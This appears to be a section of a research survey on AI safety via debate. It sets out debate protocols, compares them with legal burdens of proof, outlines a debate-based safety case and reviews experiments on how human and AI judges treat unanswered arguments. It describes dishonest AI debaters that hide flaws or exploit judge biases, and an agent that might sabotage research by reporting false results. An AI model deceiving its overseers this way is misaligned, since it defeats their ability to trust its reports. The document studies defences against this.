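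Barnes and colleagues illustrate the format with a debater who claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When challenged, the debater claims there are five primes up to 10, and then that two are "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the claim about two primes is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If the range starts above 5, the claim is false because 7 is the only prime in it. A debater who leaves the phrase vague can later choose whichever meaning is convenient.

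To prevent this, an opponent may cross-examine a copy of the debater taken just after it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot tailor its answer. In the example, it says that the range starts above 5, and the claim fails. If a copy refuses to take a position on a point, the opponent can show the judge that refusal, and the debater should not be able to rely on the point afterwards.

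If a debate ends early because nobody has challenged an objection, the judge should assume that each conceded objection would probably have succeeded and that the remaining claims have no obvious flaws. If the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge makes neither assumption, following Christiano's distinction. Judges should also assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so they may accept anything both debaters agree on.

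Barnes and colleagues are "pretty sure" that it is wrong to instruct judges to assume a conceded objection is probably right, because a debater may concede strategically, when contesting the point isn't worth the risk. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning if it concedes an objection and an 80% chance of winning a round about the objection. Challenging the objection would stake the whole debate on that round, so the debater should concede. The judge then assumes the objection is probably right, even though it had only a 20% chance of succeeding. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should therefore raise any objection that has a better chance than that.

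These rules also assume that an argument is correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. Like every rule that relies on an opponent to point out errors, they fail when an argument is long and neither side can locate its flaw.

### Checking only the disputed step

A debater can avoid that failure by writing out an argument in enough detail for the opponent to check all of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires debater A to state every step of its reasoning. Debater B then names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step, using the earlier steps it depends on. A wins if the step is right, and B wins if it is wrong. If A's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by redoing the work. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

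The judge never looks at the other steps. After training, the two systems still debate, but no human takes part. Instead of relying on a verdict, the user trusts A's output unless B points out a flaw.

In the merge debate, side A would have to document how every part of the program works, including the log entries that show when each write finishes. If side B said that the lock opens too early, the judge would check those entries. A would not need another turn to reply, so it could not lose by running out of turns, but it would have to anticipate the objection. Side B also takes a large risk in choosing a step to challenge, because it loses the whole debate if that step is right, even if there is a real error elsewhere.

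A second version of the protocol allows for disagreement among human judges. For each step, A states the probability that a person would judge it a certain way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use a review of studies on caffeine and learning as an example. A leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If B objects, raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. If B never objects, A's conclusion stands.

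The number of ratings grows with the square of K, which measures how far small changes in the judgments can move the final conclusion. The number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published proof require about 20 million ratings of a single disputed step. Such constants are usually far larger than necessary, and nobody would run the protocol with these.

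### When neither side can find the flaw

The main advantage of splitting a question is that the debaters explore only a small part of the argument, and they lose this advantage if they must write everything down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but makes the prover lose when neither debater can find an error. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice says whether each estimate is too high, too low or about right, and chooses the subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judges one small claim. Bob only has to express reasonable doubt about where a mistake might lie.

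Suppose the final claim in the merge debate is that every write finishes before the lock opens, and Bob has given it a probability of 0.6. If Alice says that this is too low and the human finds the claim true, she gains 0.4. If the human finds it false, she loses 0.6. She should therefore object only if she thinks the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. If she can't know what is in the logs, she can't expect to gain from objecting, so Bob's probability of 0.6 goes unchallenged.

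The same reasoning deals with hidden flaws. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a probability of 0.9. Whichever one Alice pursues is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. Under the older rule, Bob would have to pick one to dispute, and nine times in ten he would pick a true one.

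Bob's estimates must also be consistent across rounds. If he calls a claim unlikely but then gives high probabilities to subclaims that imply it, Alice earns a reward by pointing out the direction of the error. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses once Bob contradicts himself or a human judgment contradicts him.

This arrangement can make Alice lose with a true claim, since Bob may doubt many subclaims slightly. Her argument has to withstand such doubts, a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly,

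P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

The errors may be related to each other in any way. Suppose a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the majority takes errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If one picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a probability of 1/4 of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, because a single error in a random step always breaks it. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. The revision of July 2026 corrects this.)

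Only an honest prover needs stability. Without it, an honest estimator can still win on average against a false argument, but a true argument may also fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true but fragile arguments from false ones. Side A would therefore need overlapping tests in the merge debate, so that doubt about any one test mattered little. This could be hard, since a single fault can make a program unsafe. For arguments that depend on every step, such as mathematical proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply proofs a computer can check.

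The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. Each extra subclaim per round multiplies the bound on the computation Bob needs by at least eight, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

### Objecting that an argument is fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that handles the same class of questions without some of these drawbacks. As before, Bob can choose which subclaim to dispute, but he can instead show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in her subclaims, in which case she loses immediately.

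In one example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object that her argument is fragile, and Alice then loses even if she is right about all 50.

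Bob leaves 65 of the 66 papers unchallenged, but the judge doesn't have to treat his silence about them as an admission. Bob chooses the remaining paper at random, so checking it gives some evidence about all 66, much as an auditor learns about a company's accounts from a sample of invoices.

One check is weak evidence, however. If the debate has three levels and Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim at each, he catches a lie in only 1 of 64 debates on average. After 300 debates, the chance that he has missed it every time is below 1%. Running 300 debates is still far less work than checking the nearly one million claims at the bottom of a tree with three levels and 99 branches at each point.

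The repetition makes the judge's mistakes matter more. The theory treats human judgments as correct. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, independently each time, and one rejection were enough for Alice to lose, an honest Alice would get through 300 debates without losing only about 5% of the time.

Li and colleagues prove that honest play is each debater's best strategy on each individual question, whatever the other debater does. They also show that a protocol that can only put questions to the judge cannot use substantially fewer human judgments on these problems. To reduce the number substantially, designers would have to use some knowledge of how human judgment works.

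Other work from 2026 removes the opponent, so there is no silence to interpret. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single prover and a verifier. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person reviews one model's answer and accepts it only on the basis of checks it has passed, so an unchecked claim gets no credit. The method needs limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. If each of three checks passes a false claim at most 20% of the time, regardless of the other checks' results, the claim passes all three at most 0.8% of the time.

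### The protocols in legal terms

The table matches each rule to the legal burden that seems closest.

| Protocol or rule | What the party must do | Result of failure | Closest burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate, opening answer | Either debater states its best answer at the start | A better answer comes too late | Claiming |
| Original debate, splitting | Bob names a half that is wrong | Alice's total stands | Contesting |
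| Christiano's rule | The opponent challenges a claim while enough turns remain | The judge treats the claim as defensible | Contesting |
| Conceding or challenging | A debater challenges an objection to its argument | The objection becomes part of the argument | Contesting |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A writes out every step | A has no argument for B to check | Production |
| Doubly-efficient debate | B names a wrong step | A's conclusion stands | Contesting |
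| Prover-estimator debate | Alice shows that Bob's estimates are wrong | Bob wins | Persuasion |
| Fragility objection | Alice offers an argument that survives small errors | Alice loses at once | Production |

The comparison with the burden of contesting is inexact because challenging a claim is much riskier in an AI debate than in court. A defendant in a civil case can deny several facts, be wrong about one, and still win. In doubly-efficient debate, B gets one challenge and loses the debate if it fails. This rule prevents blanket denials, but it also means that B may leave a claim unchallenged without accepting it.

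In doubly-efficient debate, A must give the complete argument before anyone has questioned it, which is far more than the burden of production requires in court. The fragility rule is even less like the legal burden, because it concerns the form of Alice's argument rather than the amount of evidence. Courts often decide cases on one decisive document, but Li and colleagues' protocol would reject an argument that depended on a single paper out of 99.

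In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, has something like a default burden of persuasion, so if she fails, her claim is merely unproven. But Bob, the estimator, must do more than a defendant who only raises a doubt. He must express his doubt as a probability, and if he gives a true claim a probability of 0.1, Alice can gain 0.9 by pursuing it. Alice carries the burden whichever answer she gives, so she would also carry it if she called the change unsafe.

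### What a safety case needs from debates

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument assumes that training has made the agent good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it stays about as honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some mistakes.

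The rules about unanswered arguments matter most for the second claim, that success in debates indicates honesty. If an agent can win by speaking last or by hiding a flaw where nobody will find it, frequent wins are poor evidence of honesty and support only the first claim, that the agent debates well.

The sketch doesn't need every unchallenged statement to be true, which suits a protocol whose guarantee holds only on average. Under the conditions of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε reflects how reliably those conditions hold and how close training has come to the best strategies. At ε = 0.01, up to 50 of 1,000 answers could be wrong. A company could accept that error rate if its engineers can undo a bad merge, but probably not if one bad merge destroys everybody's data. The company can also detect when training has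 failed, because the prover's average payoff falls below a known threshold if it cannot find stable arguments it can defend.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the concern that an honest debater that follows the rules may still reveal information it should have kept private. No rule about unchallenged claims would address this. In the merge debate, side A might answer B2 truthfully by quoting the program's logs, and the quoted lines might contain a user's password.

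## How human and AI judges treat unanswered arguments

Formal rules and debate protocols prescribe how a judge should treat an unanswered argument, but a judge who simply reads a debate and picks a winner may treat it differently. Researchers can test this by giving some judges a debate that contains a reply and others the same debate without it. Few studies do this. Most compare different debates, where a side that leaves a point unanswered may be losing for other reasons as well.

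### People, objections and replies

*Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan et al., 2010) came close to a direct test. People rated their confidence in a conclusion when the argument for it stood alone, when a second argument attacked it, and when a third argument defeated the attacker. Confidence fell after the attack and recovered only partly after the defence. Grounded semantics predicts a full recovery. The categoriser fits better because under it a reply restores only part of the score that an argument lost to an objection.

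These readers trusted arguments that had survived an objection less than arguments that had drawn none. This could be a mistake in a real debate, but they had no opponent to observe, so the absence of an objection gave them no information about how well an argument would withstand one.

A judge's graph may also differ from the one the researcher intended. Polberg and Hunter (2018), in *Empirical evaluation of abstract argumentation*, showed people dialogues in stages and asked how far they agreed with each statement and how the statements were related. Readers often saw relations that the researchers had not intended, and they expressed more degrees of agreement than accepted, rejected and undecided. If a reader doesn't recognise a statement as a reply, the argument it answers is unanswered for that reader. The dialogues gained replies as they went on, but no comparison group read the same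 dialogues without them.

In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) varied the whole pattern of attacks and found that preferred semantics predicted people's judgments better than grounded semantics did. This finding is more relevant to the stress runs, which attack each other in a cycle, than to B2, the unanswered argument that the lock opens too early.

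Bailenson and Rips (1996), in *Informal reasoning and burden of proof*, had people read short conversations and say which speaker had the burden of proof. Readers tended to choose whoever had made the first claim. The question was about responsibility, so the answers don't show whether a speaker who fails to reply loses the argument.

Evidence from real debates is only correlational. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang et al., 2016) studied 108 public debates in which the audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more support won. Winners tended to spend more of the discussion on their opponents' points, while losers kept promoting their own. Audiences may punish a side that ignores its opponents, but a side with good answers also has more reason to take up the other side's points and might have won anyway.

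### Debates about detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran an experiment in which AI debaters argued before human judges about four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave three speeches: the facts, the accusation and the rebuttal. The judges had not read the story. Each of 400 people judged one debate and received a bonus for naming the real culprit. The analysis included 369 of them.

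The researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in four ways, each meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment: relying on information from earlier in the debate, including logical fallacies, using professional jargon, or making the speeches longer. Across all four methods, rewriting a side's speeches raised its share of the verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant.

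Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out a new fallacy or explain that the jargon added nothing. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent can do this. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of unanswered rhetoric, and the experiment cannot show how much of that effect a good reply would remove.

The longer speeches are the closest match to an added argument without a reply, because they include one more supporting reason that the opponent's unchanged speeches could not have taken into account. They had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but this estimate does not separate the effect of the missing reply from that of length. The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away, so ordinary persuasive writing might have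 a smaller effect.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, so about 63% chose the first speaker in one group and 59% in the other. The second speaker gave the last rebuttal, which nobody could answer, and surprisingly seems to have gained nothing from it. However, the order was the same in every version of a given story, so the difference in accuracy may be due to the stories. With only two stories in each group, one misleading clue could have a large influence.

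### Language models and the last speaker

Early tests of language models as judges found the opposite preference. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last. This result was statistically significant for every pair of labels the prompts gave the two sides. The labels and each side's position in the prompt also influenced the verdict.

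*Debatrix* (2024) reports a more extreme case. In British parliamentary debating, two teams speak in the opening half of a debate and two in the closing half. GPT-4 always picked a closing-half team as the winner, usually the team that spoke last. The researchers conjecture that when all the arguments are similarly strong, a model may prefer the last speaker, who can refute the others without being refuted. If so, GPT-4 was informally treating the debate as grounded semantics treats a chain of arguments, where the last argument is accepted because nothing attacks it.

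Both findings are correlations between the order of speaking and the verdict. Neither study added or removed replies, so the last speech may have been convincing for some reason other than going unanswered, such as summing up the whole debate. Deleting the last speech and asking the model to judge again would help test this. If the verdict consistently moved to whoever now spoke last, the missing reply would be the likely cause. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated these tests on current models.

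A preference for the last speaker differs from a preference for an answer's position on the page. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), some AI judges favoured answer A over answer B even after the researchers swapped the arguments. GPT-4-Turbo and human judges showed this bias to a similar degree. A judge can correct for it by hearing the debate a second time with the labels exchanged. The same method doesn't remove the advantage of speaking last, because a reply makes little sense before the argument it answers.

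The same study found that adding rounds did not make judges more accurate in debates, though it did help in "consultancy", where a single model argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent. If missing replies had been the judges' main difficulty, more rounds should have helped in debates too. But each extra round also brings new arguments, and those in the final speeches still have no reply.

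The AI judges in that study were overconfident, while the human judges were underconfident. An overconfident judge who may merge a change only when more than 90% sure it is safe will merge too many changes, even if the threshold is sensible.

### Can models work out what has been answered?

To treat unanswered arguments consistently, a judge must know which ones they are. Sanayei and colleagues tested this indirectly. They took debates that already had a graph showing which arguments attacked or supported others, but gave language models only a numbered list of the arguments in their original order. The models ranked the arguments by strength, and the researchers compared each ranking with the one that the QuAD formula produces from the graph.

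The material contained 325 arguments and 303 links between them. Some came from DebatePedia, an online collection of arguments for and against proposals, and the rest from the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. The table gives the average rank correlation for four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. A correlation of 1 means the model's order matches the formula's, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

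| Debates | Number of arguments | Simple instructions | Three worked examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

With simple instructions, the models' rankings barely correlated with the formula's. Worked examples made the rankings agree much more closely, especially in short debates. Llama 3.1 405B did better than smaller models in the same family, but DeepSeek R1, a larger model built for step-by-step reasoning, did worse than the other four models on DebatePedia.

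The researchers then shuffled the arguments without changing any of the hidden links. Shuffling cannot affect the formula's ranking, but Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play, even with worked examples. The model apparently relied on the order of the conversation to work out which arguments answered which. A judge that does this may treat an argument as unanswered if the reply comes much later.

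The models were also tested on reconstructing the graphs. Given three worked examples, they scored 0.71 on DebatePedia and 0.56 on the play, where a score of 1 means finding every link and adding no false ones. In the merge debate, missing just one link, from B2 to A2 (the argument about the lock), would reverse a judge's verdict on A1 (the argument from the tests).

A model can judge reasonably and still have a low correlation with the reference ranking. Because every argument started at 0.5, that ranking puts a weak argument that nobody answered above a good one with a single objection, and a model that reversed the order would score lower. The study also never compares the same debate with and without a particular reply, so it measures how well the models follow a graph but not how much a missing reply hurts the side that failed to make it.

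#### Calculating labels from an explicit theory

Models make mistakes even when they receive all the rules. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) tested 18 models on symbolic problems with premises, inference rules, conflicts, and preferences that decide which attacks succeed. One of the twelve tasks was to find the status of several claims under grounded semantics.

On this task, Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but got every claim right in only 35.8% of the problems. That rate fell from 72.5% at the five simplest levels to 10.0% at the five most complex. Wrong answers were more common for claims that depended on long chains of reasoning and for claims whose correct status was "undecided". The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completely solved 82.4% of the problems across all twelve tasks. The researchers did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

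A partly correct set of labels is of little use if the one wrong label is on the claim that decides the debate. An ordinary program can calculate grounded labels exactly and with little computation, so there is little reason to use a language model for that step. Turning the debaters' words into the graph is harder, and Deveci and colleagues mostly bypass that step by stating the problems in symbols.

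### Letting a formula give the verdict

In rough outline, Han and colleagues have language-model agents take the parts of a debate's speakers. Each agent writes one argument for or against the claim that a particular side won. In a second layer, each agent writes one argument that supports a first-layer argument and another that attacks one. A model rates every argument and every link, and a version of DF-QuAD combines the ratings into a score. The verdict is "true" if the score is at least 0.5.

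The method was tested on 2,186 true-or-false questions from six collections, including online debates, US Supreme Court cases and discussions about deleting Wikipedia articles. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the audience, court or community had decided, so accuracy here measures how well the method predicts decisions rather than how well it finds the truth.

| Who or what gives the verdict | Accuracy |
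|---|---|
| A language model that reads the debate | 74.38% |
| A "decision model" that reads the debate and returns a probability | 76.99% |
| A language model that also sees the generated graph and the ratings | 75.07% |
| The formula, with the main claim starting at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| The formula, with the decision model's probability as the starting score | 78.41% |

The best version of the formula beats the decision model by 1.42 points, or about 31 questions. Most of its advantage over a language model that just reads the debate depends on the starting score. With a neutral start, the formula does hardly better than that model. The formula helps mainly when the decision model's confidence is low. On questions where that confidence was at least 80%, the formula corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33.

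ArgLLM, an earlier method that generates its own arguments for and against a claim instead of following the speakers, did much worse. Its accuracy was 65.69% with one layer of arguments and 64.64% with two. Applying a formal semantics therefore does not guarantee a better verdict, and using a poor graph can make verdicts less accurate than using no graph.

The study's closest approximation to adding replies is its comparison of one layer with two. With only the first layer, the arguments about the main claim go unanswered, and accuracy is 78.32%. Adding the second layer raises accuracy to 78.41%, a difference of about two questions, so the extra replies had almost no effect on average.

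Second-layer attacks could still decide a single case. In a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the side in favour won, but the decision model gave this outcome a probability of only 38.5%. Two second-layer arguments attacked first-layer arguments against that outcome, objecting that emotional anecdotes do not establish causes and may not win over undecided voters. With both attacks in the graph, the final score was 0.526 and the verdict was correct. When the researchers set the weight of both attacks to zero, the score fell to 0.492 and the verdict was wrong.

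The speakers in the debate may never have made those two points, because the agents can add reasons and replies to the graph from the model's own knowledge. This protects a speaker who ran out of time, but it also has the judge argue part of the case. A burden of claiming would exclude such additions.

#### Labelling the evidence

Han and colleagues' fact-checking method gives the model grounded labels only as advice. In one example, the question is whether a very hot pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline describes a burn, but the article under it attributes the injury to violent vomiting. The article's text has the higher credibility score, so grounded semantics rejects the headline, and the model correctly answers "no".

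For most questions, the labels add nothing. When the model retrieves ten passages, grounded semantics accepts all of them in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the collection, because no passage successfully attacks another. Han and colleagues therefore also tested a version that uses the labels only when at least one passage is rejected. This version scored higher than the same language model without labels in all six comparisons, by 0.17 to 3.08 points.

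Labels without credibility scores may even reduce accuracy. On a collection of questions with conflicting web pages, the model was right 78.23% of the time without labels or credibility scores, 76.72% with labels alone, 78.52% with scores alone and 80.33% with both. One possible explanation is that the model treats "accepted" as an endorsement, although a passage from a poor source gets this label whenever nothing attacks it. A credibility score would show that the source is poor. However, the differences are small and come from only one collection.

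### Scoring each challenge with its rebuttal

A judge can also compare arguments one exchange at a time. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system that does this for questions without a settled answer. Each AI agent keeps a structured record of its position, with a strength between 0 and 1 for each definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim. The agents challenge parts of each other's records, and a separate language model scores each challenge and its rebuttal for logic and ethics.

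Let c be the weighted average of the challenge's two scores, r the same average for the rebuttal, and τ a margin that the user sets. The challenge succeeds if c − r ≥ τ, and the rebuttal succeeds if r − c ≥ τ. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved.

| Verdict | What the defender must do or gains | Challenger's points | Defender's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge succeeds | Weaken at least one part of its position | +1 | −1 |
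| Rebuttal succeeds | The defended part becomes slightly stronger | −0.5 | +1 |
| Unresolved | Record a new open question | 0 | +0.25 |

The rules require a defender to respond to every challenge by refuting it, conceding it or deferring. Deferring is closest to giving no answer, but the adjudicator's definition doesn't assign it an automatic result. The definition also has no separate verdict for a challenge without a rebuttal, because the adjudicator always considers the two as a pair.

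If the rule were extended to score a missing rebuttal as 0, a challenge would win only if it scored at least the margin τ. With a margin of 0.2, the adjudicator could accept B2 at a score of 0.6 and leave a vague complaint unresolved at 0.1. Like any standard of proof that requires a minimum strength, this would stop weak arguments from winning by default, provided the adjudicator could recognise them unaided.

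Unresolved exchanges slightly favour the defender, much as they would if the challenger bore the burden of persuasion. In one experiment, an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debated whether free will exists. The Empiricist had the higher average in eight of the ten debates scored only on logic, while the Supernaturalist came first or tied in nine of the ten scored only on ethics.

With ethics alone, nearly three quarters of the exchanges were unresolved. The quarter point for surviving an unresolved exchange made up about half of the Supernaturalist's average score, although that agent would have been ahead without it. The experiment varied the scoring standard but not whether arguments were rebutted. Since the question has no agreed answer, the results also can't show which standard makes an adjudicator more accurate.

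### Trials that state a burden of proof

In these studies of AI debates, no judge was told which side should lose if the arguments balanced. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which judges see the same AI debate with different burdens of proof, so it is unknown whether judges would follow such an instruction.

The merge debate could be used to test how judges treat unanswered arguments. In the first version, side A answers B2 with the program's logs. In the second, A has another turn but spends it on the documentation, and in the third, the debate stops before A can speak again. Some judges would be told that the side saying "safe" has the burden of persuasion, some that the side saying "unsafe" has it, and some nothing about a burden. Judges who treat silence as evidence should believe B2 more often when A had a turn and ignored B2 than when A had no turn. The assigned burden should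 change verdicts mainly among judges who say they are unsure.

Such a trial would need about 390 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in verdicts from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Each group would be larger than the whole detective study, and nine groups would take about 3,500 people. AI judges would be much cheaper, but asking one model 390 times about the same transcript would mostly measure its reaction to that transcript. The trial would need many different debates, and the researchers would have to know the right answer in each.
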